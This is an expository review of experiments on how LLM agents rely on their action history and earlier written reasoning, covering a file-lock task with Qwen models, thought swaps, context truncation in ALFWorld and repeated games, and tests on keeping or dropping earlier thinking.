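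The stale note itself led one of the models to make more mistakes. Acting without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the newly locked file 10 times without the note in its prompt and 31 times with it. The note had almost as much influence after the toggle made it false as it had while it was true, when it raised the number of moves from 10 to 36. Qwen3.5-9B showed no such increase, with 20 attempts on the newly locked file without the note and 17 with it.

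One of the experimenters read all 21 reasoning texts after which Qwen3-8B tried to move the newly locked file. Every one concluded that the file was unlocked. In every case, the background job had also toggled the same file earlier in the episode, as happened to beta.log in the episode above. In eleven of the texts, the model wrote that the job had toggled the file "again" and still drew the wrong conclusion. The other ten did not clearly separate the new toggle from the old one. (Earlier toggles were common in these histories, at 64 of 75, so they can't explain the errors on their own.)

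These failures show why it matters whether a thought is grounded. The model misread the history when it wrote its latest thought, and the agent then did what that thought recommended. An observer who looked only at the action would think the agent had ignored an announcement.

To test whether the model was confusing the two toggles, the experimenters reworded the announcements so that each one named the command it followed and described a separate event. The new labels contained no lock values or toggle counts. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's attempts to move a newly locked file fell from 26 to 13 of 75, and its correct moves of newly unlocked files rose from 16 to 26. Its update sensitivity rose from 0.27 to 0.40. Without reasoning, the labels had no clear effect on update sensitivity (0.09 before, 0.06 after). Qwen3.5-9B rarely made this mistake, so the labels changed little for it.

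The labels changed only the history, and they improved the action only when the model could write a new thought. This is fairly clean evidence that the history affected the action through the thought, because the model wrote all of the reasoning itself. The size of the effect is less certain. When the experimenters repeated the test with the original wording, the reasoning agents issued the same command as before in only 96 to 117 of 150 decisions, and Qwen3-8B's attempts on newly locked files rose from 21 to 26 with no change in the prompt. Because of this variation, they ran both wordings in the same session. All 13 avoided violations were in histories with an earlier toggle of the same file, which is where the labels should help.

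### What the reasoning has to contain

Reasoning might help for reasons unrelated to its content. It makes the prompt longer, and each extra token gives the model more computation before it acts. The experimenters therefore froze 400 histories per model and compared the next command after five kinds of insertion:

- nothing
- the reasoning the model wrote for that history
- filler made of as many full stops as the reasoning had tokens
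- reasoning the model had written for a different episode
- an accurate table of every file's lock and location

Only the model's own reasoning for the same history gave the full benefit. The filler failed, so extra length was not enough. Reasoning from another episode is a harsh control because all the episodes use the same four file names, so it contains many definite claims about alpha.log and beta.log that are false in the new history. When the experimenters inserted this reasoning and then asked the models about the locks, the answers became less accurate for every file.

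The table's failure is more surprising, because the table gave the model the facts that the reasoning was supposed to reconstruct. With the table, Qwen3-8B's checks fell from 155 to 18 and its move commands rose from 79 to 148. A smaller share of its attempts were violations, but the total number of violations did not fall. So putting the correct state near the end of the prompt can't be the only way reasoning helps. When the model reasons, it also applies the rule to the facts and chooses a command, and it seems to need that step as well.

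This does not establish how reasoning helps. A row of full stops matches the number of tokens but contains no intermediate results for a later step to build on. Mouseli and Moayedi note that their comparison of agents with and without reasoning does not hold the amount of computation fixed, so they do not claim that the agents without reasoning fail because they have too few steps to compute the answer.

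### Swapping thoughts between two histories

The experiments so far compare good thoughts with poor ones or none. The experimenters also ran a full thought swap to separate the history's direct effect from its effect through the thought.

The researchers started from a saved history in which only the opening message gave evidence about whether a certain log file was locked, with no later toggle, check or command bearing on it. They changed that one value to make a second version, so the file was locked in one history and unlocked in the other. The model wrote its reasoning separately for each. The researchers then paired each history with each piece of reasoning and had the model issue a command immediately. The table shows how many times the model moved the file, with the average log-probability of the move command in brackets. There were 114 pairs of histories for Qwen3-8B and 104 for Qwen3.5-9B.

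| Model and history | Reasoning written for the locked history | Reasoning written for the unlocked history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, file locked | 0 (−29.3) | 43 (−13.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | 0 (−21.8) | 45 (−12.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | 0 (−12.7) | 41 (−7.0) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked | 0 (−10.1) | 41 (−6.5) |

With Qwen3-8B's history held at "locked", changing the reasoning raised the number of moves from 0 to 43 of 114. In more than a third of the pairs, then, the agent tried to move a file that was described as locked in its own prompt. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the count by at most two, from 43 to 45. The change in reasoning therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference in moves between the two ordinary cells. For Qwen3.5-9B, changing the history under fixed reasoning did not change the count.

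The log-probabilities show an influence of the history that the counts miss. They record how likely the model found the exact command to move the file, even when it chose something else. For Qwen3-8B, the two ordinary cells differ by 17.2, from −29.3 to −12.1. This difference can be split in either order:

- Changing the reasoning first adds 15.7, and then changing the history adds 1.5.
- Changing the history first adds 7.5, and then changing the reasoning adds 9.7.

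The direct effect of the history is thus 9% or 44% of the total, depending on which reasoning is in the prompt when the history changes. For Qwen3.5-9B, it is 8% or 42%. The larger shares occur when the prompt already contains reasoning that the file is locked and the move has almost no chance. If the logarithms are natural, an increase of 7.5 makes the move about 1,800 times as likely on average (taking the geometric mean), yet the agent still never made it. The history had some direct effect, but too little to change what the agent did.

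The lock value in the history mattered mostly by changing the reasoning the model wrote. When the models acted without reasoning, changing the lock value had only a weak effect on their commands, and they moved the locked file in 4 pairs (Qwen3-8B) and 9 pairs (Qwen3.5-9B). With the reasoning they wrote for the locked history, neither model moved the locked file in any pair. The results without reasoning also count against the explanation that reasoning had crowded out the history, because they show little direct use of the history to displace.

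The earlier objection to off-policy text also applies to the transplanted reasoning here, since the model would probably not have called the file unlocked after a history that showed it as locked. But the two histories differ only in one lock value, so the rest of the reasoning fits both. In the grid world, by contrast, the transplanted reasoning came from a different grid altogether. Okcu and colleagues found that, even with about 90% of that reasoning in place, the forced action agreed with it in only 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of matched pairs. In the file-lock task, the same reasoning produced 45 moves in its own history and 43 in the other. If Qwen3-8B gave less weight to reasoning it would not have written, this hardly affected its choice of command.

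The selection of histories also limits the result, because the filter left out cases in which the original agent went on to act on the file in question. In most of the remaining pairs, the model did not move the file under either piece of reasoning, presumably often because another command was more pressing. For Qwen3-8B, about a quarter of the reasoning texts also hit the 3,000-token limit before they were finished. In the 66 pairs where both texts were complete, reasoning separated the two versions as strongly as before.

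### Which part of the thought the action follows

A swap replaces everything the model wrote, including its plan for the next command. To test whether the statements about the lock mattered alone, the experimenters edited only those statements in the model's reasoning, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. As a control, they put the same words in capital letters.

In the locked history, the edit raised the log-probability of moving the file by 4.2 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, but it never led either model to move the file. These increases were 28% and 23% of the effect of a full swap. The capital letters had almost no effect.

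One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still had the words "don't touch" next to the name and still concluded that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent locked report.txt and left alpha.log alone. This fits the idea that an action depends mainly on the conclusion and plan in a thought, and less on the facts that supported them. That would also help explain why the accurate state table had so little effect.

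The edit can't prove this, however. The rule for finding statements missed some, such as sentences about several files at once, and the unedited history still showed that the file was locked. The edit also came after the model had finished its plan, so the stated lock value could have been decisive during planning but had little influence afterwards.

### Locks toggled after the opening message

In the main swap, the relevant fact appeared in one line and never changed, so the model had to find it but didn't have to track any changes. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore built further pairs of histories, 122 for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. In each pair, the file again started locked in one history and unlocked in the other, but the background job had since toggled the lock, so the file that started locked was now unlocked and vice versa.

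Without reasoning, both models handled these pairs badly. Qwen3-8B had no pairs in which the agent's command and its answer to a question about the lock both followed the current value by a clear margin, and Qwen3.5-9B had three. Both outputs followed the outdated opening value in 53 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 47 for Qwen3.5-9B.

When the experimenters swapped the reasoning, Qwen3-8B again acted on the reasoning it was given, even when it conflicted with the model's own history. Qwen3.5-9B repeated its earlier behaviour less clearly, and the paper limits the claim about toggled locks to Qwen3-8B. This may be because Qwen3.5-9B is more cautious after a toggle. In the test with outdated notes, it checked a newly locked file 36 times out of 75, and it moved a newly unlocked one only 8 times. If the reasoning for both histories recommends a check, swapping it will not change the command. Only Qwen3-8B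 shows strong reliance on transplanted reasoning when the agent must work out whether a file is locked from a sequence of events, which is the situation the task was designed to create.

### What the models could report without reasoning

An agent without a thought might still represent the correct lock value internally. To check, the experimenters asked the model a one-word question about a file's lock and trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations.

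On Qwen3-8B, the probes identified the locks with an average accuracy of 0.79, about the same as the 0.77 reached by a classifier that used only the words visible in the prompt. Guessing would give 0.50, and replaying the history gave 1.00. Newly fitted probes scored about 0.9 on files whose stated value was still current, but only 0.54 to 0.61 on files whose stated value was out of date. (This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random locked case above a random unlocked one, so guessing would give 0.5.) Qwen3-8B's direct answers were worse than guessing on the files with outdated values because they favoured the old value.

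The grid agent sometimes walked into a wall even when it had information that the wall blocked its way. The file-lock results suggest instead that the model often did not compute the current lock value until its reasoning step. After a toggle, linear probes found little sign of a correct value that the model had computed but failed to use, though they can miss information stored in other forms.

The experimenters also used *activation patching* to find out which parts of the prompt passed the lock value on to the output. They ran the model on a pair of histories that differed in one lock value and copied some of its activations from the locked run into the unlocked run. They then measured what fraction of the difference between the two runs this recovered:

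R = (patched output − unlocked output) / (locked output − unlocked output)

A value of 1 means the copied activations reproduce the whole difference, and 0 means they have no effect. The experimenters compared two outputs after identical histories: the probability of the move command and the answer to the question about the lock. For the command, copying activations at the history tokens other than the stated lock value recovered up to 0.57 of the difference in Qwen3-8B and up to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-9B. For the answer, the same tokens recovered at most 0.19 and 0.06, respectively, and the question's tokens accounted for most of the effect.

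A model's answer about a file is therefore weak evidence about what its next command depends on. The comparison is imperfect because the answer and the command differ in length and in the text that prompts for them, and Mouseli and Moayedi do not conclude that the model stores the lock twice. Accurate decoding also doesn't identify what the model uses. One probe ranked the locks almost perfectly on ordinary prompts (a score of 0.98 to 0.99), but patching along the direction it learned recovered at most 0.02 of the difference in the answers.

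### How far the results extend

The two main models come from the same developer and are small by current standards. Within the Qwen3 family, reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and agents without reasoning improved gradually with model size. A much larger model might track three toggles without writing anything down, and its history could then have a larger direct effect than it had here, but the study did not measure this.

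The environment also favours new reasoning over old. An episode lasts only eight turns and the full list of events stays in the prompt, so the model can work through it from the start at every turn. Agents that work for hours often have their early observations cut or summarised. An old thought may then be the only record of an event, and deleting it would remove evidence that the model could not reconstruct.

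## Experiments that remove or change the history

The thought swaps in the file-lock task isolated the direct effect of the history. Most experiments on an agent's history are simpler. The experimenter deletes, shortens or replaces part of the record, lets the agent write a new thought, and compares its behaviour with that of an agent given the original record. This measures the *total effect* of the history, both directly and through the new thought, which was 0.90 in the invented knife example.

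The total effect is what matters to a developer who wants to shorten a prompt, because a deployed agent will write its own thoughts from whatever history remains. It doesn't show how the history influenced the agent.

These experiments usually let the agent run to the end of the task and then report a success rate, which reflects the combined consequences of a deletion over the whole run. For example, an agent that no longer sees that it searched a drawer may search it again, and may fail the task because of the wasted turn. The success rate is therefore not comparable with the effect of a changed history on a single command.

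The effect of deleting part of the history also depends on what other information the agent has. Suppose again that the agent needs to know whether it has washed the knife. If the latest observation describes the knife as clean, the agent does not need the earlier steps. If two earlier messages mention the washing, deleting one leaves the other. If the history contains outdated or misleading material, deleting it may improve the agent's choices. A small effect may therefore mean that the model makes little use of its history, or only that it did not need the deleted part.

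### Dropping old messages in ALFWorld

In ALFWorld, the latest observation is rarely enough for an agent to act on. The game's reply may show what is in one cabinet, but not which other cabinets the agent has searched or whether the apple in its hand is already hot. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested what happens in ALFWorld when the software that manages an agent's prompt removes old messages.

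The agent, running on Llama-3.1-70B, played 30 tasks five times under each of four policies. One policy kept the full history. The other three kept the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) and the four most recent messages, roughly two rounds of action and observation. One of these three kept nothing else. Another also kept the agent's plan, a list of intended steps that the model had written near the start on request, along with the request itself. The third instead inserted a reminder of the plan whenever a predictor trained on the model's activations triggered one, about six times per run.

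| What stayed in the prompt | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| Four latest messages | 33 | 22.0% |
| Four latest messages and the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| Four latest messages and reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7% |

Dropping the old messages reduced the agent's successes by more than half, and keeping the plan did not restore them. This is plausible, since a plan written at the start of a run can't include what the agent found or did afterwards. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly re-inserting the plan changed the number of solved tasks by at most one. Mehta and Datta recommend that developers preserve a broader description of the task's state, including important results and unfinished subgoals.

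The experimenters kept this test's totals for each policy but not the results for each task, the launch settings or the step limit, so they give no standard errors. A rough calculation suggests that chance does not explain the main gap of 34.7 percentage points. Even if all five runs of a task always ended the same way, leaving only 30 independent results per policy, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error. The differences among the three shortened prompts are far too small to rule out chance.

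The test also removed observations, actions and thoughts together, so it can't show which of them the agent needed. It is unclear whether the task instruction was in the system prompt or in an early message. If it was in an early message, the three shortened prompts omitted it. But then the plan should have helped more than it did, because it would have restated much of the task.

### Changing the record at a fixed length

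Deleting messages shortens the prompt, which may itself change the model's behavior. An experimenter can avoid this by replacing the old record with one of the same length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Memory Curse* with agents that play repeated games against copies of themselves.

In the Trust Game, one of the four games, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 10 points per round if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than 10. Games last up to 500 rounds, and the players know that another round is 99% likely. Before each choice, the model reasons in writing about the rules and the visible record of past rounds. The experimenters first varied how many past rounds were visible, from none to 80, for seven open-weight models in each of the four games. The table shows how often the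 players cooperated in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No past rounds | 2 past rounds | 80 past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

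Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as "cursed", meaning that cooperation declined as more of the past became visible. They call the other ten "immune" because cooperation stayed above 90% at every length from two rounds to 80. With no visible rounds, however, nine of the ten cooperated at most 54% of the time. These nine therefore needed some history to cooperate reliably, but two rounds were enough. An experimenter who compared only two rounds with 80 would find almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the agents ignored their history.

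The decline in the other combinations is harder to interpret because the agents' own moves make up the history they see. After a player defects, a long window keeps the defection visible for many rounds, which may provoke more defections. So the agents with long windows saw more rounds, and those rounds had less cooperation.

In the replacement test, the experimenters used the Trust Game with 80 visible rounds, keeping the most recent rounds and replacing all the earlier ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. When only the last two rounds were real, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The recovery shrank as the experimenters kept more real rounds. The record always covered 80 rounds, so its length can't explain the difference.

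This is good evidence that the agents responded to more than the latest observation, since the experimenters altered only older rounds. The size of the effect is less informative, because the final cooperation rate reflects both the invented rounds and the real ones that followed. Once the invented record leads an agent to cooperate, the recent real rounds become more cooperative too, and they encourage further cooperation.

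In another comparison, two players in the same game saw different amounts of history, one the last two rounds and the other the last 80. Llama-4-Scout cooperated 32.3% of the time with the short view and 4.2% with the long one. In all five models, the player with the long view cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points, even though it faced the more cooperative opponent.

A long record often reduced cooperation more when the model reasoned in writing before choosing. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only 6.9% of the time in the Trust Game when it reasoned first, but always cooperated when it had to choose immediately. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning often lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. Words associated with cooperation also became 57% rarer in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning as the record grew from two rounds to 80. These results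 are consistent with the record affecting choices through the written reasoning, although the experimenters did not test this by swapping reasoning between records.

Their results also include a case where the thought seems to have mattered little. When the record grew from two rounds to 80, Llama-4-Scout's average reward in the Trust Game fell from 8.44 to 4.60 with reasoning and from 8.39 to 5.37 without it, so the longer record changed the model's choices even when it wrote no thought first. In the file-lock task, by contrast, changing the lock value had only a weak effect on agents that did not reason. This may be because a model can continue a long run of defections by copying the pattern, but has to connect a lock value to the right file and rule.

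### Shorter histories that do no harm

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) adapts nine laboratory tests for rodents, such as mazes and a box with levers, into small maps drawn in text. The agent is not told its goal and has to discover it from rewards. Bugaud varied the number of past observation-action pairs in the prompt of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, and found that the model did better with less history.

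| Past observation-action pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% |
| 5 | 31.1% |
| 10 | 26.7% |

Bugaud suggests that the model has trouble telling relevant observations from stale ones. The trend is steady, but its size is uncertain. Each rate comes from one run with 15 trials per test. Bugaud's other comparisons also used five pairs by default, and the same model with the same settings succeeded 45.9% and 46.7% of the time in them. Repeating the same condition could therefore change the result by about 15 points, half the gap between the shortest and longest histories.

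At each turn, the model could write itself up to 500 characters of notes, which stayed available at every history length. Even the agent with one past pair could therefore still use information from earlier steps. The experiment compares a short record with notes to a long record with notes. It supports the idea that a model's own summary can replace old observations, but it doesn't show that the model could do without information from earlier steps.

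One of the nine tests makes that unlikely as a general rule. In the radial arm maze, the agent must collect food from several arms without revisiting any, so it has to keep track of its earlier choices. The best open-weight model solved 10% of these trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved all of them with the same interface. Bugaud did not vary the history length for the stronger models, so a longer record might not hurt them.

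Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Omit*, made much smaller deletions. Their agent ran on Qwen3-8B in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it must find and buy a product that fits a description. They removed either the thought or the observation from a single turn, testing each turn from the first to the twelfth, and let the agent finish the task. They compared the success rates on 200 tasks with those of an agent that kept everything.

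Removing a thought from the middle of a run tended to improve success and reduce the amount of text, but removing one from the first turn or the last few turns hurt performance. Observations showed a similar pattern. The agent could do without those from turns 2, 4 and 6, but when it lost a later one, it succeeded less often and wrote more reasoning, apparently to make up for the missing information. Ning and colleagues give early search results as an example of what an agent no longer needs later. Once the agent has chosen a product, the list it chose from is probably less useful than the page of the product it is about to buy.

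There is no obvious reason why turns 2, 4 and 6 should be expendable when turns 3 and 5 are not. A success rate over 200 tasks has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so some of this pattern may be due to chance. The broader difference between middle and late observations is more believable.

Deleting one turn at a time also misses the agent's reliance on information that appears more than once. If two product pages both show the size the customer asked for, the agent can lose either page without harm but may fail if it loses both. So even if each of twelve turns can be deleted harmlessly on its own, deleting all twelve together may cause failure. Ning and colleagues later trained a version of the model to choose what to leave out. It omitted thoughts or observations from three or four turns per task, mostly in the middle, and its success remained comparable to that of much larger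 models. This shows that an agent can be selective about its record after suitable training, but not that an ordinary agent does not use its record.

### Equal scores from different choices

An agent may behave quite differently after its history is deleted, even if its success rate stays the same. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, using an agent that searches for good proteins, catalysts and reaction conditions. The agent proposes a small batch of experiments, receives the results, and repeats this ten times. They tested it with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets with known results.

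The agent's prompt normally lists every candidate it has tested, with the result. The agent can also call a tool, a statistical model fitted to the same results, which estimates how good each untested candidate is and how uncertain that estimate is. When the experimenters removed the list but kept the tool, they could not establish any difference in score between the two versions.

Removing the list did change the agent's choices. With the list in its prompt, the agent tended to propose candidates similar to those it had already tested, which Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". Without the list, it chose candidates with more uncertain estimates about as often as a standard statistical method designed to explore. Its choices also more closely matched its stated intentions to explore.

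Staying close to known candidates may help on some datasets and hurt on others, which would explain why the average score barely changed. The data give some support for this (correlation 0.6, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.96), but seven datasets are too few to confirm it. Even after the list was deleted from the prompt, the tool still gave the agent indirect access to everything in it. The experiment therefore tested whether the agent needs the results in its prompt, and the agent would probably have done worse with no access to them at all.

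Akke and colleagues use their finding to question a 2025 conclusion by Gupta and colleagues that such agents were insensitive to experimental feedback. Gupta and colleagues had shuffled the results among the tested candidates and seen little change in performance. But shuffling leaves the list of tested candidates intact, and an agent that stays close to those candidates will keep searching in much the same region whatever their results. An experiment that changes only one part of the history can't show whether an agent depends on the rest.

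An agent's success rate can stay the same even when its history affects many of its results. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without its history. With the history, it solves 20 of the tasks it had failed and fails 20 that it had solved. Its success rate is still 50%, but the history has changed the outcome of 40 tasks. Comparing results task by task would reveal this, as long as the experimenter also repeats the unchanged condition, because agents that reason can vary a good deal between identical runs, as they did in the file-lock task.

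### Experience from earlier tasks

The same difficulty affects the broadest study of this kind, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It examined agents that store material from earlier tasks and retrieve some of it for each new task. The record of the current task stayed intact throughout, so the study concerns a different kind of history from the previous experiments. It tested whether agents act on stored experience, a property it calls *experience faithfulness*. An agent counts as faithful if changing the experience changes its behaviour substantially.

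The experience comes in two forms. *Raw experience* is the step-by-step record of a similar task that an agent completed successfully. *Condensed experience* is short, general advice drawn from earlier tasks, such as looking up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. The experimenters changed the experience in the following ways.

| Change | Raw experience | Condensed experience |
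|---|---|---|
| Empty | Text removed, introductory line kept | Text removed, introductory line kept |
| Irrelevant | Records from unrelated tasks | Unrelated general statements |
| Shuffle | Steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Some words replaced with error markers |
| Filler | Not used | Meaningless symbols |

They applied these changes to four existing agent systems in nine environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop, simulated websites, mathematics and factual questions. The abstract gives the number of models as 13. The methods section gives it as 10 but lists 13, from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

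Changes to raw experience usually lower success rates, especially in tasks that require actions. One of the four systems, G-Memory, has several agents work together and gives them both curated example runs and records of their own past runs. With the largest Qwen3 model, it succeeded in 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks. Replacing the curated examples with unrelated ones reduced this to 47.8%, whereas replacing the condensed advice with symbols left it at 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own past runs lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Altering the advice generally affected success much less, and this difference between raw experience and advice persisted across six Qwen3 models of different sizes.

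Agents might neglect the advice because the raw records are more useful. To check this, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which supplies only condensed experience. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the advice lowered success on all four groups of simulated websites, but corrupted advice, irrelevant advice and symbols worked about as well as the original advice. The researchers suggest that the agent benefited more from superficial features, such as having a block of text in that place, than from what the advice meant. They do not explain how symbols would help an agent use a website.

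Neither form made much difference on two sets of questions that require facts from several articles. Qwen3-32B answered 62% of one set correctly with its experience intact and 63% to 65% after the changes. On the other set, it scored 48% before the changes and 43% to 47% after them. Each set had only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's existing knowledge was largely sufficient, so old examples added little.

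The strong effect of raw experience should be interpreted with some care, because these records serve as worked examples, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* had already linked agents' success to the similarity between examples and task. When an irrelevant record replaces a relevant one, part of the drop in success may come from the harm done by the bad example rather than the loss of the good one. In the irrelevant record that the experimenters print, a question about where someone's father was born leads to searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes". Emptying the record avoids this problem. When the experimenters emptied the record of the agents' own past runs in G-Memory with the largest Qwen3 model, success fell by only 6.8 points, though the agents still had the curated examples.

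Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the model's output, using gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The current task's record had the most influence in the model's later layers, and condensed experience consistently had little. But they counted the current task's observations, actions and thoughts as one block, so the result doesn't separate the influence of the interaction history from that of the latest thought.

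These tests do not establish that agents often "disregard" condensed experience. Corrupting a few words of the condensed advice leaves most of it readable. Much of the advice is also so general that a capable model might act the same way without it. If so, removing or replacing it would not show whether the model had read it. Zhao and colleagues also define faithfulness by changes in behaviour, but their main results are success rates, which can stay the same when behaviour changes.

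Their own examples show agents following the advice. They collected cases from ReasoningBank in which the agent succeeded without condensed experience and failed with it. For both Qwen models they examined, the most common problem was that the advice distracted the agent from its goal. In one case, a user asked how much money to expect back for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent cited a stored tip not to open an order's details when the total was already visible, so it answered from the list of orders and failed. Without the tip, it opened the order, checked the shipping charge and succeeded. Some of the collected failures may be ordinary variation between runs, but in this one the agent mentioned the advice in its reasoning and then acted on it.

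## Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

In the file-lock task, deleting an agent's earlier thoughts barely changed the violation rate as long as the agent reasoned at every turn. Other experiments have found large losses, and one found an overall gain.

Suppose a coding agent is looking for the cause of a failing test. It has read three files and concluded that the fault is probably in the parser. It has ruled out the cache, because the values were already wrong before they got there, and it plans to remove a debugging line at the end. If this reasoning is deleted, the prompt still contains the three files, but not the agent's conclusions or its plan. The agent can work most of this out again, but that takes more reasoning and gives it another chance to make a mistake.

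Observations do not, however, show an arbitrary choice that the agent has not yet acted on, such as which of two equally good names it picked for a new function.

The experiments below measure the total effect of retained reasoning, because the agent could write new reasoning after the deletion.

### Keeping a secret word

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that hosts a game of Hangman. The agent privately picks an arbitrary word. Each time the other player guesses a letter, the agent shows where it occurs in the word. Until the game ends, the word appears only in the agent's reasoning.

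Suppose the public conversation *H* shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and the player's latest guess *x* is "k". The host must reveal the letter if it picked "cake" and say that the letter is absent if it picked "game". An agent that keeps nothing private draws its reply from P(reply | *H*, *x*), which is the same whichever word it picked, so its reply can't be reliably right in both cases.

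Baldelli and colleagues present this as a proof that no such agent can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. The argument assumes that the host could have picked either word. A host that always picks the same word could recover it at every turn without any memory of the game. The argument therefore covers arbitrary choices but not everything an agent might leave unsaid.

The researchers tested four open-weight models in 50 games per condition. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the public record and included the revealed word. The agent passed if it had not leaked the word earlier, confirmed the word it revealed and rejected the other four.

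| What the agent kept besides the conversation | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Short private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

In the last condition, the model rewrote a block of notes at every turn. The notes were typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. So the agent needed a record of its choice but mostly did not need the reasoning that led to it.

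Keeping the reasoning helped less reliably in a second game, where the agent played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. Keeping it raised the pass rate from 14% to 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 12% to 16% for Qwen3-32B, which tended to name the illness openly. An agent may therefore handle information badly even when its earlier reasoning is still available.

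### MiniMax's test of stripped reasoning

Most agent tasks leave more traces than Hangman does because the agent's commands change files or bring up web pages. The AI developer MiniMax (2025) tested its open-weight model M2 on five benchmarks of this kind, with and without the thinking from earlier turns.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Earlier thinking kept | Earlier thinking dropped | Loss in points |
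|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | General assistant questions | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax tested its own model and did not report the number of runs or any estimate of chance variation. The post with the results also recommends MiniMax's own interface for running the model. Some of the differences may be noise. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a 2.2-point gap between two single runs would not be surprising. MiniMax's other evaluations use a 103-question version of GAIA, on which 7.8 points would be eight questions. The losses on τ²-Bench and BrowseComp are much harder to attribute to chance.

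A later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), specifies the two formats exactly. Both keep every action and observation in the history, and they differ only in whether earlier thoughts are kept. The report also mentions an experiment on removing thoughts, in which keeping them helped particularly in deep search and software engineering. It gives no figures, and the claim about software engineering is hard to reconcile with the 2025 test, where the software engineering benchmark showed the smallest loss when thoughts were dropped.

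MiniMax says the losses occur because the agent's "cumulative understanding breaks down" without its earlier thinking. The scores aren't enough to establish this, because the model's training could also explain the losses. MiniMax trained M2 on runs that interleave thoughts, actions and observations, and designed it to carry its reasoning forward, so a prompt without the old thoughts has an unfamiliar format as well as less information. In the file-lock study, Qwen3-8B-Base mostly stopped reasoning when given such a prompt. If M2 also reasoned less, part of the loss came from missing new thoughts. MiniMax did not report how much M2 reasoned with or without its earlier thoughts.

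MiniMax published the test because it had noticed that many applications were accidentally dropping M2's thinking. The widely used OpenAI Chat Completions format did not support sending reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's format did, but many applications that used it still left out the earlier thinking. MiniMax added a separate reasoning field to its version of the OpenAI format and told developers to return that field with every later request. It told developers using Anthropic's format to append the model's complete output, including the thinking, to the message history.

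### A study in which deletion raised the average

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about deleting reasoning. They tested an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash in WorkBuddyBench, a collection of long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. They wanted to shorten the prompt by removing reasoning the agent no longer needed, while keeping every action and observation.

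Their method runs after each step:

1. The software splits the thought from the step just completed into blocks at the blank lines.
2. A second model, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, reads the whole history and computes how uncertain it is about each token in the thought. The measure is entropy, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but over possible next tokens instead of actions.
3. The software averages the entropy of the tokens in each block and replaces the lowest-scoring 80% of blocks with a short placeholder.
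4. All later requests use the shortened thought, and the software never restores the deleted text.

The idea is that a predictable block adds little to what the prompt already contains. Wang and colleagues support it with a theorem. Let *B* be a block, *Y* a later outcome, *C* the text before *B*, and *R* everything else that remains in the prompt. Then

I(*B*; *Y* | *C*, *R*) ≤ H(*B* | *C*)

The left side is the information that *B* adds about the outcome, and the right side is the uncertainty about *B* given the text before it. The method only approximates this bound, because it uses a different model's predictions and averages over tokens. Because of the averaging, a long block can score low and still contain a lot of information in total.

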